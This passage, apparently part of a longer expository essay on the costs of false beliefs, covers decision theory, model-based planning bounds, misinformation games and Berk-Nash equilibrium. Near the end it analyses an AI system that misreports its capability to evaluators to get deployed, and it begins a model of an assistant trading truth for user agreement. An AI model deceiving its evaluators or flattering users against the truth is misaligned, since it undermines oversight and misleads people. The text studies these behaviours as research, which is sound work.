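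Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, contrasts *volitionism*, on which people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better, with *attributionism*, on which they are culpable whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Attributionism gives a plausible verdict on a slaveholder who sees nothing wrong with beating a slave. It is less useful for judging John, who may care a great deal about Mary and simply be wrong about a button.

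George Sher's example of Alessandra is closer to an ordinary factual error. She leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, which normally takes a few minutes. This time she gets drawn into a long dispute about a punishment and forgets the dog, which she later finds unconscious. Many people think she is to blame, even though she didn't knowingly take a risk and isn't callous. *Capacitarians* explain this by saying that she could and should have remembered. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy defends such a view and argues that volitionists' idea of control is too narrow.

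The weak point of the capacitarian view is that people don't remember or notice things at will. Still, it seems closest to how people assign blame for mistakes about plain facts, because it bases blame on whether the person had a fair chance to get the facts right. The man with the petrol would have a much better excuse for serving it to a guest if a heavy cold kept him from smelling it.

### Expected utility and the cost of an error

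Decision theorists use *expected utility* to measure how bad a mistake is for the agent, which is a separate question from how much the agent is to blame. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the agent. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility.

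Suppose for Williams's man a gin and tonic is worth 1, a petrol and tonic is worth −1,000, and drinking nothing is worth 0. If he is 99 per cent sure that the bottle holds gin, drinking has an expected utility of 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so he should not drink it. He would need to be more than about 99.9 per cent sure for drinking to be the better choice. So how confident a person has to be before treating a matter as settled depends on what happens if he is wrong.

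The Philosophers' Magazine considers replacing Parfit's several senses of "wrong" with a single sense relative to what is "given", as in "wrong, given only what she believed". It rejects this because a limited set of facts never seems to be enough to determine what someone ought to do. For example, knowing only that a woman made a promise is not enough, since it also matters whether she made it freely. Expected utility avoids this problem, but only by requiring a complete list of the outcomes that matter before the calculation starts.

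To calculate the cost of a false belief, work out each action's expected utility twice. Let B(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a* by the agent's own probabilities, and T(*a*) its expected utility by the true ones. The agent chooses the action with the highest B. The best action is the one with the highest T. Then:

Cost of the false belief = T(best action) − T(chosen action)

Both terms use the true probabilities. The agent's beliefs matter only because they determine which action she chooses. The cost can't be negative, because no available action has a higher T than the best one. (When several agents respond to each other, a false belief can raise payoffs, because it changes what the others do.)

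A courier can reach her depot by a bridge or by a ring road. The bridge route takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 80 if it is closed, since she then has to turn back. The ring road always takes 35. If the bridge is open on a proportion *p* of days, the bridge route takes an average of 20*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 60*p* minutes, which is less than 35 when *p* is above 0.75. The cost of her decision in minutes is the average time of the route she takes minus the lower of the two averages.

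The courier believes the bridge is open on 95 per cent of days. She expects the bridge route to take 23 minutes on average, so she always takes it.

| How often the bridge is really open | Average time by the bridge | Better route | Cost of believing 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | Ring road | 15 minutes a trip |
| 70% | 38 minutes | Ring road | 3 minutes a trip |
| 80% | 32 minutes | Bridge | Nothing |

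At 80 per cent, her belief is wrong by 15 percentage points, but she loses no time because someone who knew the truth would take the same route. A much smaller error can lose her time if the belief and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If she believed 76 per cent and the truth was 74, she would take the bridge when the ring road was better, though she would lose only 36 seconds a trip.

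Suppose the agent's estimate of each option's value is wrong by at most *ε*. At worst, she underrates the best option by *ε* and overrates a rival by *ε*. So she still chooses the best option if it is really ahead by more than 2*ε*, and otherwise she loses at most 2*ε*. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this for an agent that picks among candidates by their estimated values. The rule is cautious, as the courier's case at 80 per cent shows. She underestimates the bridge's time by 9 minutes, and the bridge is really ahead by only 3, so the rule doesn't guarantee that she will choose correctly. She does so because her error favours the route that was already better.

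### What a check would be worth

Now suppose the courier could find out each morning, at no cost and without error, whether the bridge is open. She would take the bridge when it is open and the ring road otherwise. Decision theorists call the resulting improvement the *value of information*, an idea usually credited to Ronald Howard's 1966 work.

She believes the bridge is closed on one day in twenty. If she is right, checking would reduce her average trip from 23 minutes to 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 35 = 20.75, a saving of 2.25 minutes. If the bridge is really closed on half of days, checking would reduce the average from 50 minutes to 27.5, a saving of 22.5. The saving is ten times larger because the check saves time only on closed days, 45 minutes each, and there are ten times as many of them as she expects.

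Her false belief accounts for only 15 of those 22.5 minutes. A courier who correctly believed the bridge had a 50 per cent chance of being open would already use the 35-minute ring road, and the check would still save her 7.5 minutes by showing her which days the bridge was open. Those 7.5 minutes are due to uncertainty, which she would have even with perfectly accurate probabilities.

A confident false belief therefore lowers the perceived value of the check that would expose it. If the courier were 99 per cent sure that the bridge was open, the check would seem to save her 27 seconds, and if she were completely sure, it would seem to save her nothing. Its real value would be 22.5 minutes in both cases. If the check takes a five-minute phone call, a courier who is 95 per cent sure will decline to make it. Given her belief, that is the right decision, even though calling would save her 17.5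 minutes a trip on average. The check's perceived value is also limited to 11.25 minutes, which it reaches when she is exactly 75 per cent sure that the bridge is open. If she were any less sure, she would already be taking the ring road, and the check would seem to save her less.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* that free evidence never has negative expected value for a coherent Bayesian (someone whose probabilities are consistent and who updates them by the standard rule), as judged by her own beliefs. They add that when those beliefs are misspecified, free evidence can in fact leave her worse off on average.

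Suppose the courier correctly believes that the bridge is open on half of days, and so takes the ring road. A free radio bulletin also reports it open on half of days. She is certain that the bulletin is accurate and expects it to save her an average of 7.5 minutes a trip, but it is a recording with no connection to the day's traffic. When it reports the bridge open, she takes the bridge and averages 50 minutes. When it reports the bridge closed, she takes the ring road, which takes 35. The free evidence therefore lengthens her average trip by 7.5 minutes, from 35 to 42.5.

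Parikh and colleagues study a more realistic version, in which a retailer orders stock using a simulator fitted to past demand. If a shop sells out of its usual order, the retailer can't tell from the sales figures whether a larger order would also have sold, and trying one could leave her with unsold stock. The researchers propose limiting how much she may lose on such trials, but she has to calculate the loss with the same simulator, updated as new data come in. An error in the simulator can therefore also distort the estimated cost of the trials that might reveal it. In their simulation of a fleet of vending machines, when unsold stock cost little, no way of collecting data improved on the original simulator's recommendations by more than a few per cent. When unsold stock was expensive and demand had shifted at many machines, strategies that ran experiments did best in most scenarios.

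### Errors over a sequence of decisions

The courier's trips are independent, but many decisions affect later ones. If she has a round of deliveries and a wrong belief about one road makes her late for her first customer, she may also miss the second and have to plan the rest of the round from a position she did not expect.

The standard description of such problems is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (here between 0 and 1), and moves to a new state with certain probabilities. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ once for every step of delay. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

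The agent plans with a model that may be wrong about rewards and about the probabilities of the next state. Let *r* be the largest error in expected reward at any state. Let *d* be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, taken as the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the model gives the bridge a 95 per cent chance of being open and the true chance is 50 per cent, the "open" and "closed" probabilities are each wrong by 0.45, so *d* is 0.9.

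The *simulation lemma*, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh in 2002, limits how far the model can misjudge the value of any policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form:

Error in a policy's value ≤ *r*/(1 − γ) + γ*d*/(2(1 − γ)²)

The first term is a reward error repeated at every step. The second contains 1 − γ squared because the model puts up to *d*/2 of the probability on the wrong states at each step, and each time this can affect all the reward still to come.

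The cost of planning with the model is at most twice this error. The agent picks the policy that looks best in her model. At worst, the model undervalues the truly best policy by the full amount and overvalues the one she picks by the same amount. This is the 2*ε* rule again, applied to whole policies. So the loss from planning with the wrong model is at most:

2*r*/(1 − γ) + γ*d*/(1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so looking ten times further ahead makes it a hundred times larger. The largest possible total reward also grows tenfold, so the increase relative to that total is closer to tenfold.

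Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma becomes far too pessimistic for long horizons. In the usual proof, the model can misplace another *d*/2 of the probability at every step without end, which soon comes to more than all the probability there is. They instead track the *overlap*, the share of probability on which model and truth still agree. At least 1 − *d*/2 of it survives each step, so it shrinks towards zero but can't go below it. This gives a new limit on the error in a policy's value:

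1/(1 − γ) − (1 − *r*)/(1 − γ(1 − *d*/2))

With no reward error, the two formulas compare as follows:

| γ | *d* | Largest possible total reward | Original limit on the value error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

In the last row, the original limit is nearly five times the largest total reward the agent could receive, so it is uninformative. The new limit is the best possible for the value of a single policy, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In their case, the agent actually stays forever in a state with a reward of 1, but her model gives her a probability of *d*/2 at each step of falling permanently into a state with no reward.

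That model is wrong in the same direction at every step, and in the state where the agent spends all her time. Real losses are often much smaller than the limit, partly because real models are seldom wrong in this way. The lemma uses the largest error anywhere, even if it occurs in a state the agent hardly ever visits, and errors that raise some estimates and lower others may partly cancel out.

The other reason, which also protected the courier at 80 per cent, is that an error does no harm unless it changes what the agent does. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* tries to explain why learning systems often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still inaccurate. The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. He proved that the loss is at most proportional to the estimation error raised to the power 1 + *ζ*,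 where *ζ* is larger when small gaps are rarer. If *ζ* is 1, reducing the error to a tenth reduces this limit to a hundredth.

According to *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), the damage comes mainly when the gap between two actions is about as large as the error. The agent is unlikely to confuse the actions when the gap is large, and confusing them hardly matters when it is tiny. But the paper also warns that errors can spread from one state to another as the agent updates her estimates. A clearly inferior action can then look best because it leads to a state whose value she has badly overestimated. The courier, for example, might judge every road out of the depot accurately and still take the wrong one because she is badly wrong about the district at the other end.

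## False beliefs among several agents in one game

Other drivers act on their own beliefs, whereas the courier's bridge is open or closed regardless of what anyone believes. If every driver in town expects the others to crowd onto the bridge, they all take the ring road, which jams while the bridge stands nearly empty.

Game theorists call an interaction like this a *game*. It consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A *best response* is an action that gives a player her highest possible payoff, given what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium* everyone plays a best response, so nobody can gain by changing only her own action. Textbook game theory assumes all the players know the game and know that the others know it. Without that assumption, each player chooses a best response in the game she thinks she is playing, but her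 payoff depends on the real one.

Small errors can then do far more damage than they could in the courier's case. *A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) gives an example with two players, here called Ruth and Carl. Ruth's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Ruth plays | Carl plays | Real payoffs | Payoffs both believe in |
|---|---|---|---|
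| Up | Left | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |
| Up | Right | 9, −9 | 9, −11 |
| Down | Left | −9, 9 | −11, 9 |
| Down | Right | 10, 10 | 8, 8 |

In the real game, Ruth gets 1 more from Down than from Up whatever Carl does, and Carl gets 1 more from Right than from Left whatever Ruth does. With correct beliefs, they would choose Down and Right and get 10 each. But they believe that Up and Left have this advantage, so they choose those and get −10 each.

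None of Ruth and Carl's estimates is off by more than 2. A single decision-maker with estimates that accurate loses at most twice the error, or 4, but Ruth and Carl each lose 20. Ruth loses only 1 through her own mistake, because Up is only slightly worse for her than Down. She loses the other 19 through Carl's mistake, and he loses 19 through hers.

Procaccia and Rosenschein prove that an equilibrium survives payoff errors of up to *ε* if each player's equilibrium action beats her alternatives by at least 2*ε*. Ruth and Carl's margin is 1, so errors of up to half a point would have been harmless. The earlier limit on the loss also holds in *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. If a player works out her strategy from payoffs that are wrong by at most *ε*, a correctly informed opponent can reduce her payoff by no more than 2*ε*.

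### From hypergames to misinformation games

P. G. Bennett proposed *hypergames* in 1977 to describe players who see the same interaction differently. In Bennett's model, each player has a subjective game based on her own perceptions (Trencsenyi, 2025). These games can differ in who is playing, which actions are available and what the outcomes are worth. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) applied the idea to decisions made under misperception in the oil shipping business.

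The better-known alternative is the *Bayesian game*, which John Harsanyi developed in the 1960s. Its players know that they are unsure of the payoffs and choose accordingly, whereas a player in a hypergame, like Sally, may have no doubts.

*Noisy Games* (Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki, 2023) describes a case in which false beliefs arise without a deceiver. A controller sends two robots a table of payoffs, and noise on the channel changes some of the numbers. If the designer foresaw the noise, she will have programmed the robots to treat every message as uncertain, and they play a Bayesian game. If she didn't, each robot takes its table as correct, and the two may be playing different games without either suspecting it.

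Hypergame analysis mostly concerns the games the players think they are in, while misinformation games also include the actual game. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues, 2024) defines a *misinformation game* as a list of ordinary games: the actual game, then one for each player, which is the game she thinks she is in. In a *natural misinformed equilibrium*, each player uses a strategy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium of her own game, and the actual game determines the players' payoffs. Despite the name, this combination of strategies need not be an equilibrium of any of the games.

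The players' versions of the game may even contain different actions. Varsos and colleagues handle this by adding the missing action to a player's table with a payoff so low that she would never choose it. Her behaviour stays the same, but her unawareness is now represented as a false belief, as if she had considered the action and found it terrible. That does no harm when predicting a single choice, but it would mislead anyone trying to work out what she needs to be told.

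To measure the loss, they define the *Price of Misinformation*:

Price of Misinformation = highest possible total payoff ÷ lowest total payoff in any natural misinformed equilibrium

Both totals use the real payoffs. The older *Price of Anarchy* has the same form, but its denominator is the worst total in any Nash equilibrium of the real game. Varsos and colleagues count the misinformation as beneficial if the Price of Misinformation is lower than the Price of Anarchy, and as harmful if it is higher.

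### A harmful error and a beneficial one

Suppose A means joining a shared project, which pays only if both players join, and B means working alone.

| Ruth plays | Carl plays | Real payoffs | Payoffs both believe in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A | B | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| B | A | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| B | B | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Both underestimate the shared project, so B looks better to each of them whatever the other does. They both play B and get a total of 4, when they could have had 6.

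The single-agent calculation gives a loss of zero here, because B is Ruth's best action when Carl plays B, and Carl's best action when Ruth plays B. The loss appears only when both beliefs change together.

The Price of Misinformation is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. The Price of Anarchy is also 1.5, because "both play B" is a Nash equilibrium of the real game too. Correctly informed players might also have ended up there, since A is worth playing only for someone more than two-thirds sure that the other will play it. The false belief still seems to have done some harm, because it removed any chance of reaching 6, but comparing worst cases shows no harm.

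The test also works only when the totals are positive. In Procaccia and Rosenschein's game, the Price of Misinformation is 20 ÷ −20, or −1. This is below the Price of Anarchy, which is 1, so the test would classify a loss of 40 points as beneficial.

False beliefs can benefit players in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose the authorities have dropped a fine of 3 for defecting, but neither Ruth nor Carl has heard.

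| Ruth plays | Carl plays | Real payoffs | Payoffs both believe in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |

Informed players would both defect and get a total of 2, but Ruth and Carl both cooperate and get a total of 6. The Price of Anarchy is 3 and the Price of Misinformation is 1, the lowest it can be when totals are positive.

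Ruth's own false belief still lowers her payoff by 2, since she could have had 5 by defecting while Carl cooperated. Each player benefits from the other's false belief. Each would therefore most like to be the only one who hears that the fine no longer applies, but if both hear, both end up worse off than before.

A designer could try to produce such benefits on purpose by deceiving the agents. *Coordination Mechanisms with Misinformation* (Varsos, Fasoulakis and colleagues, 2022) proposes misinforming users of a congested network about the delays on its links so that they spread out in a way that is better overall.

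### Learning from the payoffs

Players who keep getting payoffs they didn't expect will presumably change their minds. Varsos and colleagues model this with their *Adaptation Procedure*:

1. Each player chooses a strategy from an equilibrium of her own game.
2. Everyone learns the real payoffs for the combination of actions that the players chose.
3. Each player writes those payoffs into her own table and leaves the other entries alone.
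4. The players repeat this until they have nothing new to learn.

Where a player has several equilibrium strategies, or chooses at random between actions, the procedure follows every possible course of play. A *stable misinformed equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which the players learn nothing, because they already have the right payoffs for everything they might play. In a game with finitely many actions, the procedure always stops, and at least one such equilibrium exists. Berk-Nash equilibrium is a related concept from economics, for agents who fit a wrong model to their data.

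In the project game, the players stop correcting their beliefs immediately, because both expect 2 from playing B and receive 2. They never see the payoff from the shared project, so they keep missing out on a combined 2 every round. The players who cooperate for fear of a fine also receive exactly what they expected. Even the players who get −10 each see nothing that would correct their beliefs, because "Up, Left" is the only row of their table without a mistake.

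Suppose Ruth now defects by accident in the game with the abolished fine. She gets 5, Carl gets 0, and both correct their entries for that outcome. Ruth then prefers to defect. Carl has seen her escape the fine, but his entries for his own defection haven't changed, so he still expects to pay it and goes on cooperating. They keep getting 5 and 0 indefinitely. A real person in Carl's position would surely suspect that the fine had gone for everyone. The procedure leaves out this kind of inference, where one surprise leads someone to doubt several beliefs at once.

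Learning does help in Varsos and colleagues' own example, where Ruth and Carl hold different false beliefs:

| Ruth plays | Carl plays | Real payoffs | Ruth believes | Carl believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2, 7 | 0, 3 | 2, −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 7, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ruth thinks she is in a prisoner's dilemma and plays 2. Carl thinks the game is zero-sum and plays 1 or 2 with equal probability. Their total is 9 or 2, an average of 5.5. (The paper gives 4.5, but this doesn't follow from its payoffs.) Once Carl plays 1, both learn that "2, 1" really pays 7 and 2. From then on, Carl prefers 1, Ruth still prefers 2, and their total is always 9.

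That is a Nash equilibrium of the real game, but both players still have false beliefs about what would happen if Ruth played 1. Neither player knows that "1, 1" would give them a total of 12.

With infinitely many actions, accurate feedback can make a player steadily worse off. In another of the paper's examples, the actions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action *x* pays 1/*x*, but the player thinks each action pays 1 more than it does. She starts with action 1, which is the best, but receives 1 instead of the 2 she expected. She expects 1.5 from action 2, so she switches to it, receives 0.5, and moves on to action 3. Untried actions always look better to her than the ones she has tried, so she never goes back.

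Where the players end up can also depend on the order in which they learn things. Varsos and colleagues ran the procedure on randomly generated games, following every possible course of play. Two players with two actions each could pass through an average of 7 different sets of beliefs. With four actions each, the average was 10,653.

### What the players believe about each other

In a natural misinformed equilibrium, each player acts as if everyone saw the game as she does. The concept does not account for what she thinks the others believe.

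This matters in the project game if only Ruth underestimates the shared project. She plays B. Carl knows the real payoffs, and if he assumes that Ruth does too, he may well play A. He then gets 0 and she gets 2, so their total is 2, half of what they got when both were wrong. If Carl knows what Ruth believes, he plays B and the total is 4 again. So correcting one player's false belief can lower the total payoff if that player doesn't know that the other's belief is still false.

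A player can also benefit from her own false belief when others know about it. Suppose Carl, in Varsos and colleagues' example, knows both the real payoffs and what Ruth believes. He can tell that she will play 2, so he plays 1, which gives him 2 points instead of 1. Ruth gets 7, the most anyone can get in that game.

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, include such beliefs in the model. A *multi-agent influence diagram* (MAID) is a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Its arrows show what affects what, and what each agent can see when she decides. An ordinary MAID assumes that everyone knows the diagram. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption and give the example of an AI system that is wrong about what an evaluation measures.

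The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system reports high or low capability, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if she deploys it. Otherwise, it gets −1 and she gets 0.

| | The real evaluation | What the system believes |
|---|---|---|
| What the human wants to know | Whether the report is true | How capable the system is |
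| What she can see | The capability and the report | Only the report |
| Her payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if the capability is low, −5 if it is high |

In the real evaluation, the human deploys the system only if its report is true, so the system's best policy is to report truthfully. The human would then always deploy it, and its expected payoff would be 1. But the system believes that the human will deploy it whenever it reports low capability, so it always reports low. That report is true nine times in ten, which gives an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The false belief therefore lowers the system's expected payoff by 0.2. It also lowers the human's expected payoff, from 1 to 0.9, although she has no false beliefs.

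### Models that contain beliefs about models

Foxabbott and colleagues build their version from *subjective models*, each consisting of a MAID and, for every agent, a probability distribution over subjective models. Because this definition is recursive, a few models can represent endless layers of belief.

The evaluation needs two models, a real one and a mistaken one. In the real model, the human is certain of the real model, but the AI system is certain of the mistaken one. In the mistaken model, both are certain of the mistaken one. As with Anne's and Sally's arrows, the system's belief leads from the real model to the mistaken one, where the human's belief leads back to that same model. So the system wrongly thinks that the human shares its beliefs about the evaluation, that she thinks it shares hers, and so on. A list of such beliefs is a *belief hierarchy*.

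The only restriction on these beliefs is the *coherence condition*, which requires an agent to give probability 1 to models in which her own beliefs are the ones she actually has. Like an agent in the standard logic of belief, she can't be wrong about her own beliefs.

Most work on incomplete information makes the much stronger assumption of a *common prior*, meaning that all the agents start with the same probabilities and differ only because they have since learned different things. The evaluation can't satisfy this assumption. The system's probability for the real model, averaged over the common prior, would have to equal the prior's probability for it. The system gives the real model zero probability in every case, so the prior would have to do the same. The human then couldn't believe in the real model either, but she is certain of it, and she is right.

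Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria still exist without a common prior, given finite models and agents who remember what they saw and did. But they think these equilibria often predict behavior poorly, because a policy has to specify what an agent would do in every model, including models she is certain are false. The human is certain that the mistaken model is false, so by her own beliefs her policy for that model makes no difference, and she could choose at random in it and still be playing a best response.

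The AI system, however, thinks the mistaken model is real, so in this equilibrium it expects the human to decide at random. It also thinks she shares its view of the game, but a rational human with that view would not decide at random. If the system always reported low capability, she would get 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 on average by deploying it and 0 by refusing. Nash equilibrium therefore allows the system to expect the human to act against what it believes are her interests.

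Their alternative, *recursive best response*, uses a finite number of layers. It fixes how someone behaves at the deepest layer, works out the best response to that, and repeats this up to the real game. For the evaluation:

1. The system believes that the human expects truthful reports. In the mistaken model, her best response would be to deploy the system only when it reports low capability.
2. The system's best response to that is always to report low capability.
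3. The real human foresees this. Her best response is to deploy the system only when its report is true.

Every agent now expects the others to act sensibly given the beliefs she attributes to them. The method also requires each agent to assign some probability to a model that allows for anything she might observe. This prevents the problem Sally had in the simple logic, where an empty basket left her with no possible worlds.

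The result depends on what is assumed at the deepest layer, and the method doesn't specify that assumption. Suppose the system thought the human expected its reports to be unrelated to its capability. Under the mistaken model's payoffs, her best choice would be to ignore the reports and always deploy the system, again for an average of 0.4. The system would then expect her to deploy it whatever it reported, so a truthful report would be as good as any other.

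## Predicting whether experience will correct a false belief

Some false beliefs disappear with experience and others last indefinitely. A courier who thinks the bridge is open on 95 per cent of days, when it is really open on half, drives up to it every morning and will soon notice. Two players who work alone because they underrate a shared project won't notice anything, because working alone pays exactly what they expected. Three questions help to predict what will happen:

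1. Do the agent's hypotheses include the truth?
2. Do its actions produce evidence that bears on the error?
3. Once it has adopted the hypothesis that best fits this evidence, does the same action still look best?

Experience normally corrects a false belief if the hypotheses the agent considers include the truth and the evidence bears on it. Otherwise, the agent may settle into its mistake or keep changing its mind, depending on whether its best-fitting hypothesis leads it to repeat what it did.

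### Updating on evidence

In *Bayesian updating*, an agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis. After each observation, she multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how probable the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the courier considers only an optimistic hypothesis, that the bridge is open on 95 per cent of days, and a pessimistic one, that it is open on 50 per cent. She starts 99 per cent sure of the optimistic one. A closed bridge is ten times as likely under the pessimistic hypothesis, so each closed day divides the odds on the optimistic one by 10. Each open day multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9. After five open days and five closed ones, the odds have gone from 99 to 1 in favour of the optimistic hypothesis to about 41 to 1 against it.

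This works only because she initially gave the pessimistic hypothesis some probability. If her prior had been zero, no evidence could have raised it, because updating multiplies the prior.

Now suppose that she considers only 95 and 70 per cent, and the truth is still 50. A colleague tells her every evening whether the bridge was open, so her evidence doesn't depend on her route. Neither hypothesis is true, but one is closer to the truth. The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

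D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*y*) ln(P(*y*)/Q(*y*))

Here P(*y*) is the true probability of observation *y*, Q(*y*) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it, and the sum runs over all possible observations. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and positive otherwise. It is 0.83 for the 95 per cent hypothesis and 0.09 for the 70 per cent one. The difference, 0.74, is the average daily rate at which the evidence favours 70 per cent, so the odds on 95 per cent roughly halve every day. Within a month or so she will be practically certain that the bridge is open on 70 per cent of days.

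Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. As evidence accumulates, an agent's beliefs concentrate on whichever of her hypotheses diverge least from the truth. If the truth is one of her hypotheses, its divergence is zero and she finds it. Otherwise she becomes more and more confident of the closest wrong hypothesis, so near-certainty after long experience is no sign that a belief is true. The courier's error happens to be harmless, because the ring road, which she takes at 70 per cent, is also the better route at 50 per cent.

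### Evidence that never arrives

Suppose the courier has no such colleague and thinks the bridge is open on 50 per cent of days, when it is open on 90 per cent. She would readily consider the higher figure if she saw evidence for it. But she takes the ring road, which always takes 35 minutes, as she expects, and she never sees the bridge. The bridge route would average 26 minutes, so she loses an average of 9 minutes a trip for as long as she works there.

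Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1993) call such a state a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player's action is a best response to her beliefs, and her beliefs agree with everything she observes while the players act this way. Her beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. The remedy is to experiment, and a few trips to the bridge would probably be enough here. But experimenting takes effort, and someone who is confident that it will fail sees little value in it.

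An error can also survive unlimited evidence when two explanations predict exactly the same observations. Berk's theorem leaves open which of them the agent will believe, and Jin (2026) proposes an answer in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*. In Jin's example, a worker has two measures of her poor results, and both average zero. The worker's model predicts an average of *q*(*c* − *d*) for one and *q*(*q* − *c*) for the other, where *q* is her ability, *c* is how favourable her circumstances are, and *d* is a constant between 0 and 1. Both predictions are zero if she has no ability (*q* = 0), whatever her circumstances. They are also zero if *q* and *c* both equal *d*, which means she is able but her circumstances exactly cancel out her ability.

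Both explanations fit perfectly, yet Jin proves that the worker will come to blame her ability. That explanation still fits almost perfectly when *q* is only close to zero, whatever the value of *c*, so a strip of nearby hypotheses does well. The other explanation needs two coincidences at once, so only a small patch around it does well. The strip contains far more of the prior probability, and this advantage grows with the data. A worker whose circumstances are to blame would therefore end up with a false belief, even though her model includes the truth and she has reasoned correctly. This is a special case, because her prior gives such exact coincidences zero probability, but it shows that a correct model and endless data do not quite guarantee a true belief.

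### Berk-Nash equilibrium

An agent with a misspecified model can go wrong even if she experiments constantly. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, which appeared in its final form in 2016, defined the states in which such agents can settle. A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* has two conditions:

1. Each player's strategy is optimal given her belief.
2. Her belief gives probability 1 to the hypotheses in her model that are closest to the truth by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

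For a single agent who takes action *a* on a share π(*a*) of occasions, the closest hypotheses are those that minimise Σ π(*a*) D(true outcomes of *a* ‖ predicted outcomes of *a*). Each action is weighted by its share because the agent has more data about actions she takes often. Her actions therefore help determine which hypothesis fits best, and that hypothesis determines what she does next.

When the player's model includes the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if only one distribution of outcomes matches her data, and a self-confirming equilibrium if other hypotheses match the data equally well.

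One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples comes from a story told by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent and her words have no effect, but she assumes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of her words plus chance. Ordinary performances tend to follow unusually good or bad ones because ordinary performances are common. She therefore sees students get worse after she praises a good performance and better after she criticises a bad one, and she concludes that praise harms performance and criticism improves it.

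Her behaviour then feeds back into her belief. If she praises everything above average and criticises everything below it, her students do 0.8 standard deviations worse after praise and 0.8 better after criticism. In the example, she also incurs a loss when she criticises good work, and the loss grows with how good the work was. If the loss is twice the performance's distance above the average in standard deviations, criticising slightly good work looks worthwhile to her, and once she does so, the apparent benefit of criticism grows a little further. She ends up criticising everything up to about 0.88 standard deviations above the average, which is 81 per cent of all performances, when criticising half of them would be best.

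She sees the results of both praise and criticism all the time, so more experiments wouldn't help. Her model can't account for regression to the mean, whatever effect she attributes to her words.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if players' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They did not prove that it must settle, and agents who always choose exactly what looks best may be unable to reach some equilibria. Yaw Nyarko had shown in 1991 that an agent with a misspecified model can cycle forever, because each action produces data whose best-fitting hypothesis makes a different action look optimal. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, extend the two conditions to Markov decision processes and prove that at least one equilibrium exists under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the agent can't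 get permanently stuck in part of the environment. This is restrictive, since many mistakes are harmful precisely because nobody can undo them.

### An assistant that treats truth and agreement as opposites

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to AI systems. In their model, a user is wrong about something, and an assistant can either agree with him or tell him the truth. The user then approves of the reply or doesn't, and the assistant aims to win his approval.

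The assistant assumes that the user approves of agreement with probability θ and of truth with probability 1 − θ. These probabilities sum to 1, so no value of θ describes a user who usually approves of both. Suppose the user in fact approves of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of truth 80 per cent of the time.

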